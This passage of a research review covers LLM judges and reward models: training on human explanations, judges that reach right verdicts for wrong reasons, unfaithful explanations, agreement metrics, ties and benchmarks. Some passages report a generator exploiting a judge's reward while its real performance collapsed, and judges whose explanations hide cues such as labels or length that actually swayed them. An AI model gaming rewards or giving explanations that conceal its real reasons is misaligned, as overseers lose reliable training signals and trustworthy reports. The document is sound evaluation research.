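In the example, the explanation makes the model surer of one word, and entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so ΔH is 0.37. At other positions ΔH is negative because the explanation makes the model less sure. When judging a story, the student gave "originality" a probability of 0.83. The human explanation stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over "correctness", "error", "fidelity" and others. The masked version of the method ranks the positions in each judgment by ΔH, drops the 70% with the largest values and trains on the other 30%. Hong and colleagues argue that training on the dropped positions teaches the judge to repeat a particular word, while training on the rest keeps several suitable criteria available.

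The judges are Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer3-Preference after ties, multilingual pairs and many duplicates were removed. The baseline was trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded only for its verdicts. The combined average weights the overall scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 equally.

| Test | 4B, verdict reward | 4B, distilled | 4B, distilled and masked | 30B, verdict reward | 30B, distilled | 30B, distilled and masked |
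|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined average | 76.14 | 77.70 | 79.04 | 80.31 | 80.17 | 82.50 |
| RM-Bench Chat | 68.91 | 75.71 | 77.95 | 74.07 | 76.74 | 80.53 |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | 62.74 | 68.42 | 70.74 | 71.79 | 78.53 | 79.16 |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 75.76 | 80.20 | 77.78 | 80.00 | 86.26 | 85.66 |
| RM-Bench Math | 94.01 | 93.51 | 94.10 | 95.59 | 94.45 | 95.63 |
| RewardBench 2 Math | 86.34 | 85.79 | 84.15 | 87.43 | 81.42 | 84.15 |

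Explanations produce large gains where the judge has to decide what matters, as in ordinary chat, but no consistent gain in mathematics, where the criterion is obvious and the difficulty is in applying it. One would expect this pattern if the human explanations teach the judge which criteria to use, and it is better evidence for the method than the average gain.

The larger model gained nothing overall from plain distillation, so its improvement depends on the mask. The proposed mask gave 82.50, compared with 79.55 for masking random positions and 79.23 for keeping the positions with the largest ΔH. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the proposed mask beat its reverse by only 0.7 points, which could be noise from a single training run and one sampled judgment per test item. Hong and colleagues also compared mask sizes on the two benchmarks they use for their main results. If those scores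 guided the choice of 70%, the gain from masking is somewhat overstated.

The experiments also lack a control. Distillation uses human explanations, but it also differs from the verdict reward by giving the judge a separate target at every token. A teacher that saw only the correct label would show how much of the gain comes from the explanations. Hong and colleagues partly address this by also testing scoring guides that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each pair. These were nearly eight times as long as the human explanations but less useful. With these guides, the smaller model averaged 77.65 with masking and 75.61 without, the latter below the verdict reward's average. So the content of the feedback matters, and a sentence or two from someone who had to make the choice seems hard to improve on.

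### Rewarding good reasons

A developer can also keep reinforcement learning and reward the explanation as well as the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the judge's explanation with a human one. GPT-5 mini extracts the core points from both texts, leaving out minor complaints, and calculates an F1 score for how well they match. If the human explanation has two core points and the judge's has three, one matching point gives a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.4. Two matching points give an F1 of 0.8. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, or 1 + λ if the right verdict's explanation has an F1 above 0.5.

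Scoring the explanations changes what GRPO learns from a group of judgments. Suppose λ is 1 and six of eight verdicts are right, three of them with good explanations. The mean reward is 1.125, so a right verdict with a poor explanation now falls slightly below average, and training makes it less likely. GRPO can now also learn from a group of eight right verdicts, as long as some are better explained than others.

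Comparing an explanation with a human-written one works better than asking a model whether the reasons are sound. On 49 explanations that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged them directly and 86% when it matched their core points with those of a human explanation. But most preference data has no human explanations. When Wang and colleagues gave the bonus only on records that had one, the results were worse than when they rewarded verdicts alone, which they attribute to conflicting signals. They therefore train a second model to predict the bonus for the other records, and keep updating it as the judge changes.

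With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The paper reports an average of 64.8, but its seven scores average 63.4. The verdict reward averaged 61.6, so the average gain is 1.9 points rather than the 3.2 implied by the reported figure. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar reward model, which outputs only a score, averaged 68.7.

Another approach checks the steps of the evaluation. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes STEP-GRM, a judge that first lists criteria, then labels each one as favouring one response or as a tie, and finally gives a verdict. A separate 4-billion-parameter model, the probe, compares the responses on one criterion at a time without access to the judge's verdict. The judge earns a reward for each label that matches the probe's. Suppose the judge picks response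 A and labels all four criteria as favouring A, while the probe finds two for A, one tie and one for B. The judge gets full marks for the verdict, if it is right, but only half marks for the criteria. This discourages the judge from choosing a verdict first and then labelling every criterion to fit. Chen and colleagues also distil a reference list of criteria into the judge, much as Hong and colleagues distil human explanations.

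Lai and colleagues use a stricter rule that rewards a correct verdict only if the explanation also contains the key reasons from a reference written by Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares each method with a reward for verdicts alone. The figures are averages over each study's own benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Judge size | Verdict reward only | Explanations supervised too |
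|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, with masking | 4B | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| Hong and colleagues, with masking | 30B | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 7B | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | 4B | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| Lai and colleagues | 8B | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| Lai and colleagues | 14B | 76.4 | 78.0 |

Training on explanations seems to improve verdicts, usually by one to three points. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench with a similar reward. These results all come from researchers testing their own methods, so the true benefit may be at the lower end. That would still be useful, because annotators have to think of a reason anyway and can write it down with little extra work.

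*Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no reference explanations. It samples several judgments of a pair, checks whether the reasons are valid and support the verdict, and trains the judge to prefer the better-justified of two judgments even when both verdicts are correct.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

A judge with only two possible verdicts will often be right by luck or for a bad reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives an example in which a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred response B. They faulted response A for leaving out the product's name, using hashtags and breaking the limit, and B for omitting the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose B and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but found none of them. It praised B's emoji and accepted the claim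 in B's heading that it respected the limit, without counting the characters.

Lai and colleagues measured how often this happens. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair, using the human annotators' comments where they existed, and then checked whether a judge's explanation contained the decisive reasons. These are results on HelpSteer3:

| Judge | Right verdicts | Right verdicts whose reasons don't match |
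|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, not thinking | 72.8% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.5% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict reward | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, explanations rewarded too | 76.3% | 29.2% |
| RRM-32B, a trained judge | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

The last column is a percentage of correct verdicts, so 44.8% means that nearly half of the small judge's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the point. Thinking improved the reasons but not the verdicts. Most of the differences in this table would not show up in verdict accuracy.

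The exact rates are less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, graded the explanations and was one of the judges, so its rate of 5.6% means little. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 12.4% in this test, but 26.1% when Wang, Wang and colleagues compared its explanations with human ones from the same dataset. Two people can also prefer the same response for different but equally good reasons, so some of the mismatches are not errors.

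Training only on verdicts can make the reasons worse. In the table, it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.4 points and its rate of mismatched reasons by 6.9 points. The 8-billion-parameter model's reasons didn't get worse in this way, but Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a 4-billion-parameter judge. After supervised fine-tuning, 72.8% of that judge's verdicts and 58.6% of its decisions on individual criteria were correct. A verdict reward raised the first figure to 74.9% but lowered the second to 54.3%, while the full STEP-GRM method reached 76.7% and 65.8%. With the verdict reward, the judge was apparently learning to make its decisions on the criteria agree with its verdict.

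Poor reasons may matter most when the judge supplies a training reward. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter generator with two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The generator improved steadily under Qwen3-14B, but under RRM-32B its reward kept rising while its actual performance collapsed. This fits the idea that a judge with bad reasons rewards features that a generator can exploit. However, the study compared only one pair of judges, and they differ in more than their explanations.

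### Whether the explanation names the real cause

Even an explanation that a human expert would endorse may not describe how the judge reached its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it cites the features that determined the decision, and a rationalization if it persuades readers with features that did not. Nobody can observe those features directly, so the paper proposes a test that holds the texts fixed and changes a cue that should be irrelevant. If the judge's ranking and explanation both stay the same, the explanation is at least not a rationalization of a decision based on that cue.

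Judges often fail such tests. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled the responses and then swapped the labels. Judges favoured responses labelled as new (2025) over those labelled as old (1950), and responses labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's. Changing the label alone could reverse the verdict, but the explanations did not mention the labels and discussed only the quality of the text.

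*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measures, the share of verdicts that change and the share of explanations that mention the cue. Its output format puts the choice before the reason. A judge that explains first might mention the cue more often, so it would be useful to test both orders. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, thinking made Qwen3-4B slightly less sensitive to labels, raising the average share of stable verdicts from 91.2% to 93.2%, but they didn't check whether its reasoning mentioned the labels.

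The most detailed evidence comes from judges that compare recordings of speech. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) changed one property of a recording at a time. When a clip was made 6 decibels louder, five judges preferred it 58% of the time on average, counting ties as half. They preferred wordier sentences with the same meaning 71% of the time, compared with 55% for human listeners. The explanations examined for loudness came from one judge, UniSRM, and never used words such as "loud" or "quiet". At most a few percent of explanations mentioned the richer wording. The judges wrote about naturalness, clarity and intonation whichever property had changed.

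The sizes of these effects are unlikely to carry over to text. Loudness has no written equivalent, and a speech judge may respond to a sound without having learned the words for it, while a text judge can quote the sentence it criticizes. Huo and colleagues also searched only for particular words, so they could sometimes have missed explanations that referred to the change with a general term such as "prosody". The preference for wordier speech is the closest parallel to a text judge's preference for length. The experiments with labels show that text judges' explanations can also omit a cue that affects the verdict.

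The same group's *SpeechCritic* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the text studies. A 7-billion-parameter speech judge was trained first on complete judgments and then with a reward that ignored the explanations. Listeners compared explanations from before and after the reward training in 28 cases where the verdict was the same. They found the later explanation better grounded in the audio in 11 cases, the earlier one in one case, and no meaningful difference in 16. The difference is statistically significant, but the sample is small. The main reward also scored verdicts on separate dimensions such as timing and accent, so it is closer to the supervision in STEP-GRM than to a reward for a single verdict. A text judge trained only on which response won may not show the same improvement.

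*SpeechCritic* also found that explanations of wrong verdicts can be persuasive. A judge that had learned from a larger model wrote about 488 tokens per judgment, while another version wrote 322. Listeners more often preferred the longer explanations, mainly when at least one of the verdicts on separate dimensions was wrong or when both judges had picked the wrong winner, because the detail made the errors more believable. This probably applies to text too, since it depends on how people read explanations rather than on the audio.

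An explanation can be useful without being faithful, because a reader can check its claims about the responses. For example, a reader can check whether response 2 exceeds the word limit, even if the limit didn't influence the verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave judges' explanations to Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to revise the responses using only those explanations. On HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, the revised programs were correct 87.2% of the time when the explanations came from the judge trained to match human ones, and 82.3% when they came from the judge trained on verdicts alone. The same judge selected the responses in both cases, so the difference comes from the explanations.

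## Measuring agreement with people and with stronger models

Researchers test a judge model by comparing its verdicts with reference labels. The labels may come from people, a stronger model or a program that checks answers. The score depends heavily on the source of the labels, and also on the choice of pairs, the treatment of ties and the formula.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. Papers often call it agreement when the labels are opinions or another model's output. A judge can score well just by always giving the most common label. If people call 90 of 100 pairs ties, a judge that answers "Tie" every time is 90% accurate, although its verdicts contain no information about the responses.

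Macro-F1 penalises this because it calculates F1 separately for each possible verdict and averages the results with equal weight. The judge in the example has an F1 of 0.95 for ties and 0 for the other two verdicts, so its macro-F1 is 0.32.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can give opposite impressions of the same judges. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human labels on five criteria, including safety and truthfulness, for which most labels are ties. A baseline that always gave the most common label was 66.0% accurate, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it, with 68.8%. But nine of the twelve beat the baseline's macro-F1 of 28.3 (out of 100).

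Some papers weight each verdict's F1 by how common the label is, which brings back part of the problem. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.692 for the 70-billion-parameter PandaLM and 0.618 for GPT-4. Recall averaged with these weights always equals accuracy, and PandaLM-70B's recall and accuracy are both 0.6687. GPT-4's recall and accuracy differ, so the two F1 scores probably use different averages. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and the models are almost equal, at 66.9% for PandaLM-70B and 66.5% for GPT-4.

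Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if two raters assigned labels at random, each in their usual proportions. If both raters use two labels equally often, p_e is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The same correction helps compare tests with different numbers of options. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Qwen3-32B was tested on RewardBench 2 and picked the best of four responses on 73.2% of items and the better of two on 82.7% of pairs. Chance accuracy is 25% for four options and 50% for two. After correction, the scores are 0.64 and 0.65, so the judge did about equally well in both formats.

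Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all the labels are the same. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), two people checked 200 pairs that were meant to be equivalent. The two people agreed on 92% of the pairs, mainly because both called 183 of them equivalent. Two people who use one label that often would agree on about 91% by chance, so Cohen's kappa would be 0.1 or less. The paper instead reports a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50%, which gives 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84. This higher number is a fair summary of how often the two people gave the same label, but it is weak evidence of whether they could have recognised a pair that wasn't equivalent.

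### Accuracy in both orders

A judge that reads both responses together may change its verdict when their order is swapped. Suppose it judges 100 pairs in both orders and is right in both orders on 70 pairs, in only one order on 15, and in neither on 15. Its mean accuracy is 77.5%, because 140 + 15 = 155 of its 200 verdicts are right. Its consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders, is 70%. If there are no ties, mean accuracy equals consistent accuracy plus half the share of pairs on which the verdict flips.

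The baselines differ too. A judge that makes a new random guess each time has a mean accuracy of 50% and a consistent accuracy of 25%. A judge that always picks the first response also has a mean accuracy of 50%, but its consistent accuracy is zero.

Judges with similar accuracy can differ more in consistent accuracy. On JudgeBench, *JudgePanel* reports an accuracy of 63.1% for Llama-3.3-70B and 65.8% for Skywork-Critic-70B, a gap of 2.7 points. Their consistent accuracies are 46.9% and 54.7%, a gap of 7.8 points.

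Position bias also has a direction, which needs its own measure. Mikhailov and colleagues score a judge +1 when it picks the first response, −1 when it picks the second and 0 for a tie, then average over both orders. Qwen2.5-7B scored +0.48 and picked whichever response came first in both orders 46% of the time. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01, but swapping the responses still changed about a third of its verdicts, though some changed only to or from a tie. A judge can therefore score near zero even if its verdicts often depend on the order, because the changes cancel out.

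### How precise a score is

The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

An accuracy of 80% on 500 pairs has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.035, or 3.5 points either way. JudgeBench's main set has only 42 coding pairs, so a score of 60% on those has a margin of about 15 points.

Comparing two judges on the same pairs is more precise than comparing them on different pairs, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose that out of 500 pairs, judge A alone is right on 25 and judge B alone is right on 15. A leads by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the judges had seen different pairs, the margin would have been about 5 points. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't double the sample, since the two verdicts concern the same responses. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*,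 Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) allow for this by resampling whole questions, keeping every presentation of a pair together.

None of these margins covers errors in the labels or the choice of pairs, which are often larger problems.

### How often people agree with each other

No judge can match every human label when people disagree among themselves. MT-Bench is the usual source for how often people disagree. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 two-turn questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. The table gives the agreement between two people, and between one person and GPT-4 when it compares answers in pairs.

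| | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a person, second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

Dropping ties adds 15 to 19 points to every human and GPT-4 figure. It also removes about a third of the comparisons, with the number for two people on the first turn falling from 721 to 479. These figures imply that when at least one of the two people chose a tie, both chose one only about a quarter of the time. People agreed fairly well on which answer was better when both saw a difference, but poorly on whether there was a difference.

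GPT-4's 85% is higher than the human figure, but this doesn't make it a better judge than a person. If each person independently picks the better answer 90% of the time, two people agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, while a perfect judge agrees with a person on 90%. A judge can therefore exceed the agreement between individuals by predicting the majority view without any one person's occasional mistakes. In this simple model, 85% agreement corresponds to picking the better answer about 94% of the time, though the exact figure isn't reliable because real pairs vary in difficulty. The tie rule also helped GPT-4's figure somewhat, because the right-hand column leaves out the pairs on which its verdict changed with the order.

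Dropping ties raises measured agreement most for judges that often change their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time and Claude-v1 84% of the time with ties dropped. With ties counted, the figures were 64% and 53%. Dropping ties left 1,944 votes for GPT-4 and 1,475 for Claude-v1, out of about 3,060 each. In a separate test with very similar answers, Claude-v1 kept its verdict after the order was swapped only 24% of the time and otherwise almost always favoured the first answer.

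Agreement also depends on which generators are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of non-tied pairs when the two generators had similar win rates, and agreement approached 100% when one generator was much better. A human ceiling therefore applies only to the kind of pairs it was measured on, and a test full of pairs from unequal generators will make both people and judges look reliable.

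Human labels aren't entirely fixed. When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. These people called the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

### Filtering the test set

PandaLM's test set shows how the selection of pairs can raise measured agreement among human annotators. Wang and colleagues hired three trained annotators to label about 2,500 pairs of responses to human-written questions, then removed the pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed. On the remaining 999 pairs, kappa among the annotators was between 0.85 and 0.88.

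Suppose two people agree on 95% of 1,000 clear pairs and 60% of 1,500 contested ones. Their overall agreement is 74%, but it rises to 95% if a test keeps only the clear pairs. Wang and colleagues explain that the discarded pairs needed extra knowledge or information that was hard to find. This is a sensible reason to distrust the labels, but a judge will also have to compare such pairs in ordinary use.

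The human figure of 0.85, suggested as a benchmark for the judge, is a kappa, so it shouldn't be compared directly with an accuracy. The label counts allow a rough conversion, assuming each judge picked the two positions about equally often. PandaLM-7B's accuracy of 59% becomes a kappa of about 0.4, and GPT-4's 66% becomes about 0.5. Both are far below the annotators' agreement, even though the pairs were selected for being clear.

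Part of this gap comes from counting a verdict as a tie when it changes with the order of the responses. GPT-4 ended up with 330 ties and PandaLM-7B with 297, while the human labels contain only 105. At least 225 of GPT-4's ties must therefore be errors, which limits its accuracy to at most 77.5%.

### JudgeLM and agreement with a teacher

Agreement with a stronger model is cheaper to measure than agreement with people, and it is usually higher. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with the human labels. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict, which differed from the human label. A majority vote of the five therefore helped little, with a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below the best single judge's 49.4.

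JudgeLM's best-known result is its agreement with GPT-4, its teacher. Zhu and colleagues claim "an agreement exceeding 90% that even surpasses human-to-human agreement", and they put human-to-human agreement at 82%. Their figure comes from the plain 33-billion-parameter model, which agreed with GPT-4 90.06% of the time on 5,000 held-out questions from the same sources as its training data. The version with all three of their training changes, which they use in their main results, reached 89.0% without reference answers and 89.3% with them.

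The 82% is how often two people agreed on MT-Bench's second turn, with ties dropped. JudgeLM's figure differs in who supplied the labels, which questions were used and which models generated the answers. JudgeLM's test also allows ties, and that difference puts JudgeLM at a disadvantage. With ties counted, the human figure is 67%.

If a judge agrees with its teacher, GPT-4, on 90% of pairs, its agreement with people depends on which pairs the two models get wrong. Suppose there are two possible labels and GPT-4 agrees with people on 85% of pairs. The judge then agrees with people on between 75% and 95% of pairs. If its disagreements with GPT-4 are unrelated to GPT-4's errors, it agrees with people on 78%.

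Zhu and colleagues checked GPT-4's test labels and reasons by judging the validation pairs themselves, without seeing its verdicts, and then comparing the two sets of judgments. This makes gross errors in the labels less likely. The 90% is still agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people, because the results use GPT-4's annotations as the ground truth. Consistent with this, GPT-4's own agreement is left blank in a table that compares it with JudgeLM-33B.

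PandaLM's test set allows a direct comparison with human labels. JudgeLM-33B agreed with 75.2% of them, 13.8 points below its agreement with GPT-4 on JudgeLM's own validation set. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar questions rather than the change of labels, because about half of the PandaLM questions belong to categories missing from JudgeLM's data. GPT-4 scored 66.5% on the same test, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that a student can outperform its teacher. They may be right, but the comparison probably favoured JudgeLM. GPT-4's figure includes the 330 ties, whereas JudgeLM was probably run in only one order, since Zhu and colleagues criticise judging twice and recording conflicts as ties.

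### What the main test sets measure

| Test set | What it tests | Size | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | General preference in two-turn conversations | 3,355 judgments | People, mostly graduate students |
| LLMBar | Whether a response follows the instruction | 419 pairs | People |
| RewardBench | Chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning | 2,985 pairs | A mixture of human and automatic labels |
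| RM-Bench | Subtle errors, with responses in several styles | 1,327 prompts | A mixture of human and automatic labels |
| JudgeBench | Correctness on difficult questions | 620 pairs | Answer keys and program tests |

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so it needs no human preferences. The researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions several times each, then kept the questions that got both right and wrong answers and paired one of each. Since the same model wrote both responses, a judge can't rely on differences in style between generators. A second model checked the automatic grading so that a correct answer in the wrong format didn't count as an error. This produced 350 pairs, and 270 more came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

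Pairs are sometimes especially hard to judge for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 44.8% of its own. GPT-4o did slightly better on its own pairs (56.6%) than on Claude's (53.9%), though Claude's pairs were harder for all five models tested. Judging these pairs is also closely related to solving the problems. GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly and solved 54.6% of the questions. It was better at judging than solving in mathematics (75.0% judged correctly, 58.9% solved) and worse in coding (59.5% judged correctly, 73.8% solved).

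Tan and colleagues run the judge on each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guesses afresh each time would score 25% under this rule, but they compare the results with a random baseline of 50% and conclude that most trained judges do worse than guessing. JudgeLM-7B's 25.1% is about what guessing would score, while JudgeLM-33B's 35.7% is better than guessing, though still poor.

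The next table gives scores from 2026. The JudgePanel row comes from *JudgePanel* and the others from *CLM-as-a-Judge*.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 77.8 | 67.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 86.8 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
| JudgePanel, 14B | 91.3 | 87.5 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B scalar model | 97.6 | 92.3 | 76.4 |

RewardBench no longer separates the best judges well. JudgeBench does, but its scores depend more on the scoring rule. JudgePanel's score falls from 74.5% to 68.0% when it has to be right in both orders of the two responses. How a study runs a model can matter more than the model's size. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B averaged about 90 on RewardBench with thinking switched on, higher than Qwen3-32B's score here.

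The comparable MT-Bench and LLMBar scores are for models from 2024, so they probably understate what judges can do now. Under the two-order rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.5% on MT-Bench, 94.0% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, and 72.2% on its adversarial pairs.

A judge's average accuracy over several test sets can hide large differences between tasks. Li and colleagues tested JEV, a hosted judge that outputs a probability for each label and no text. It was 1.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 over 4,850 judgments. The gap was about two points or less on chat quality, safety and checking answers against supplied evidence, but between 7 and 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. They also had people re-examine disputed benchmark labels without knowing which judge had given which verdict. On the 69 disputed JudgeBench pairs, these reviewers agreed with GPT-6 on 57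 and with JEV on one.

### Ties

Studies score ties in incompatible ways. Suppose a judge picks response A when the two responses are shown in one order and outputs a tie when they are swapped. Zheng and colleagues record a tie, while Tan and colleagues record a win for A. If the judge picks A in one order and B in the other, Zheng and colleagues record a tie, which may match a human label of "Tie", but Tan and colleagues count it as an error. A scalar reward model almost never produces equal scores, so it can match human ties only if the developer treats small differences as ties.

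The prompt also affects how often a judge calls a tie. Zhao and colleagues studied prompts that tell judges to ignore citations and source labels. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash with five increasingly strict prompts, and distinguish three kinds of tie:

- A tie is correct when two answers have the same content and one merely adds citations. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of such pairs. Stricter prompts largely removed this preference.
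- A tie can be a reasonable expression of doubt when people can't separate the responses either. In one set of 100 close pairs, at least one of the two annotators chose a tie on 96. The judges called ties 96% to 100% of the time with the middle and second-strictest prompts.
- A tie is an error when there is a real difference. In another set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a necessary step in the evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer on 91.

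On this last set, Claude called ties in 28.5% of its verdicts under the second-strictest prompt, and DeepSeek did so in 21.0%. The strictest prompt, which Zhao and colleagues intended as a stress test, reduced correct verdicts to 11–15% for these two judges and to 2% for GPT-5.5. The judges still recognised plainly wrong answers with at least 93% accuracy, so a test made only of clear errors would not have revealed the problem.

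Two small open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B, showed the same general pattern, though Qwen was less affected than the commercial judges. Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-call method. The first call rewrites each answer without its citations but keeps a record of its reasoning and any missing support, and the second compares the rewritten answers. This restored the rate of correct verdicts to at least 96.5% for all five judges. However, it costs over five times as much as a single call, and the rewriting step may do part of the judging by noting what is missing. The pairs are also artificial, so the exact tie rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, the results are a good reason to report ties separately for equivalent pairs and for pairs with a known difference.

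### Prompt wording and language

*PRIMEAPE* has 2,205 pairs of responses in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, a person chose the better response or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and gave reasons. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three judging prompts that differed in wording and output format. The same judge came first with all three prompts in only four of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. The average rank correlation between prompts was 0.59, where 1 means an identical order. It fell to 0.47 without the three weakest judges, which always ranked near the bottom. A narrow lead measured with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

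Some of the differences have little to do with judgment. The three weakest judges, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, gave a readable verdict only 63% to 74% of the time, and every missing verdict counted as an error. When the prompt asked for an explanation before each verdict, their macro-F1 rose by 7.0 points on average, while their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 points. Six of the other nine judges got worse with the same prompt. Studies of small models should report the share of readable verdicts next to the accuracy, because better formatting can raise accuracy even if judgment doesn't improve.

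Scores also varied widely by language. The median judge had a macro-F1 of 56.2 in Hindi and between 35.4 and 44.5 in the other six languages. The annotators called the responses equally natural in 2.5% of Hindi pairs and 95.1% of French ones. This gap probably reflects how they used the tie option more than the languages themselves, so the higher Hindi score is not evidence that judges understand Hindi best. The non-English sets have between 86 and 200 pairs each, and the English set includes different tasks and older generators. One person labelled each pair and a reviewer checked it, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed. The scores do show that a judge's results in English are a poor guide to its agreement with a particular group of annotators in another language.

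### Agreement on pairs and on rankings

Many users care more about which model is better overall than about any single pair. A judge can be much better at picking the better model than at judging individual pairs. PandaLM's test set compares five generators with each other, which gives ten match-ups. PandaLM-7B was only 59% accurate on individual pairs, but it favoured the same generator as the annotators in nine of the ten match-ups. In the tenth, the annotators were almost evenly split, with 49 wins to 47. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators in all ten.

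An imperfect judge can still rank two models correctly if its errors don't depend on which model wrote the response. Suppose people prefer model A's response on 60% of questions, and the judge is right 80% of the time whichever response is better. The judge then gives A a win rate of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. This is lower than 60% but still above 50%, and with 1,000 questions the margin of error is only about 3 points.

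Now suppose the judge is right on 70% of the questions where A is better, which make up 60% of the total, and on 95% of the remaining 40%, where B is better. Its overall accuracy is still 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 80%. But it gives A a win rate of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44%, so it wrongly ranks B above A. Adding more questions would make this wrong result look more certain.

A preference for length can produce errors of this kind if one generator writes more than another. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons on average, and people did so in 60.2%. A judge may also favour its own responses. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and they considered their data too limited to establish a general bias. A developer can't detect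 these problems from accuracy on mixed pairs, so one who wants a ranking should compare each generator's win rate under the judge with its win rate under human labels.

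## How tuned judges perform on new tasks and newer models

Most published scores for tuned judges come from pairs that resemble their training data. In use, a judge also receives unfamiliar kinds of questions, prompts that someone else wrote, and responses from models released after its training. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested how well four judges from 2023 keep their published performance under such changes.

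### Four judges on each other's tests

JudgeLM and PandaLM compare pairs, Prometheus scores single responses, and Auto-J does both. Huang and colleagues ran the released models on one another's test sets. The first three columns below show the percentage of labels each model matched, and the last shows the correlation between its scores and GPT-4's for single responses.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
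|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

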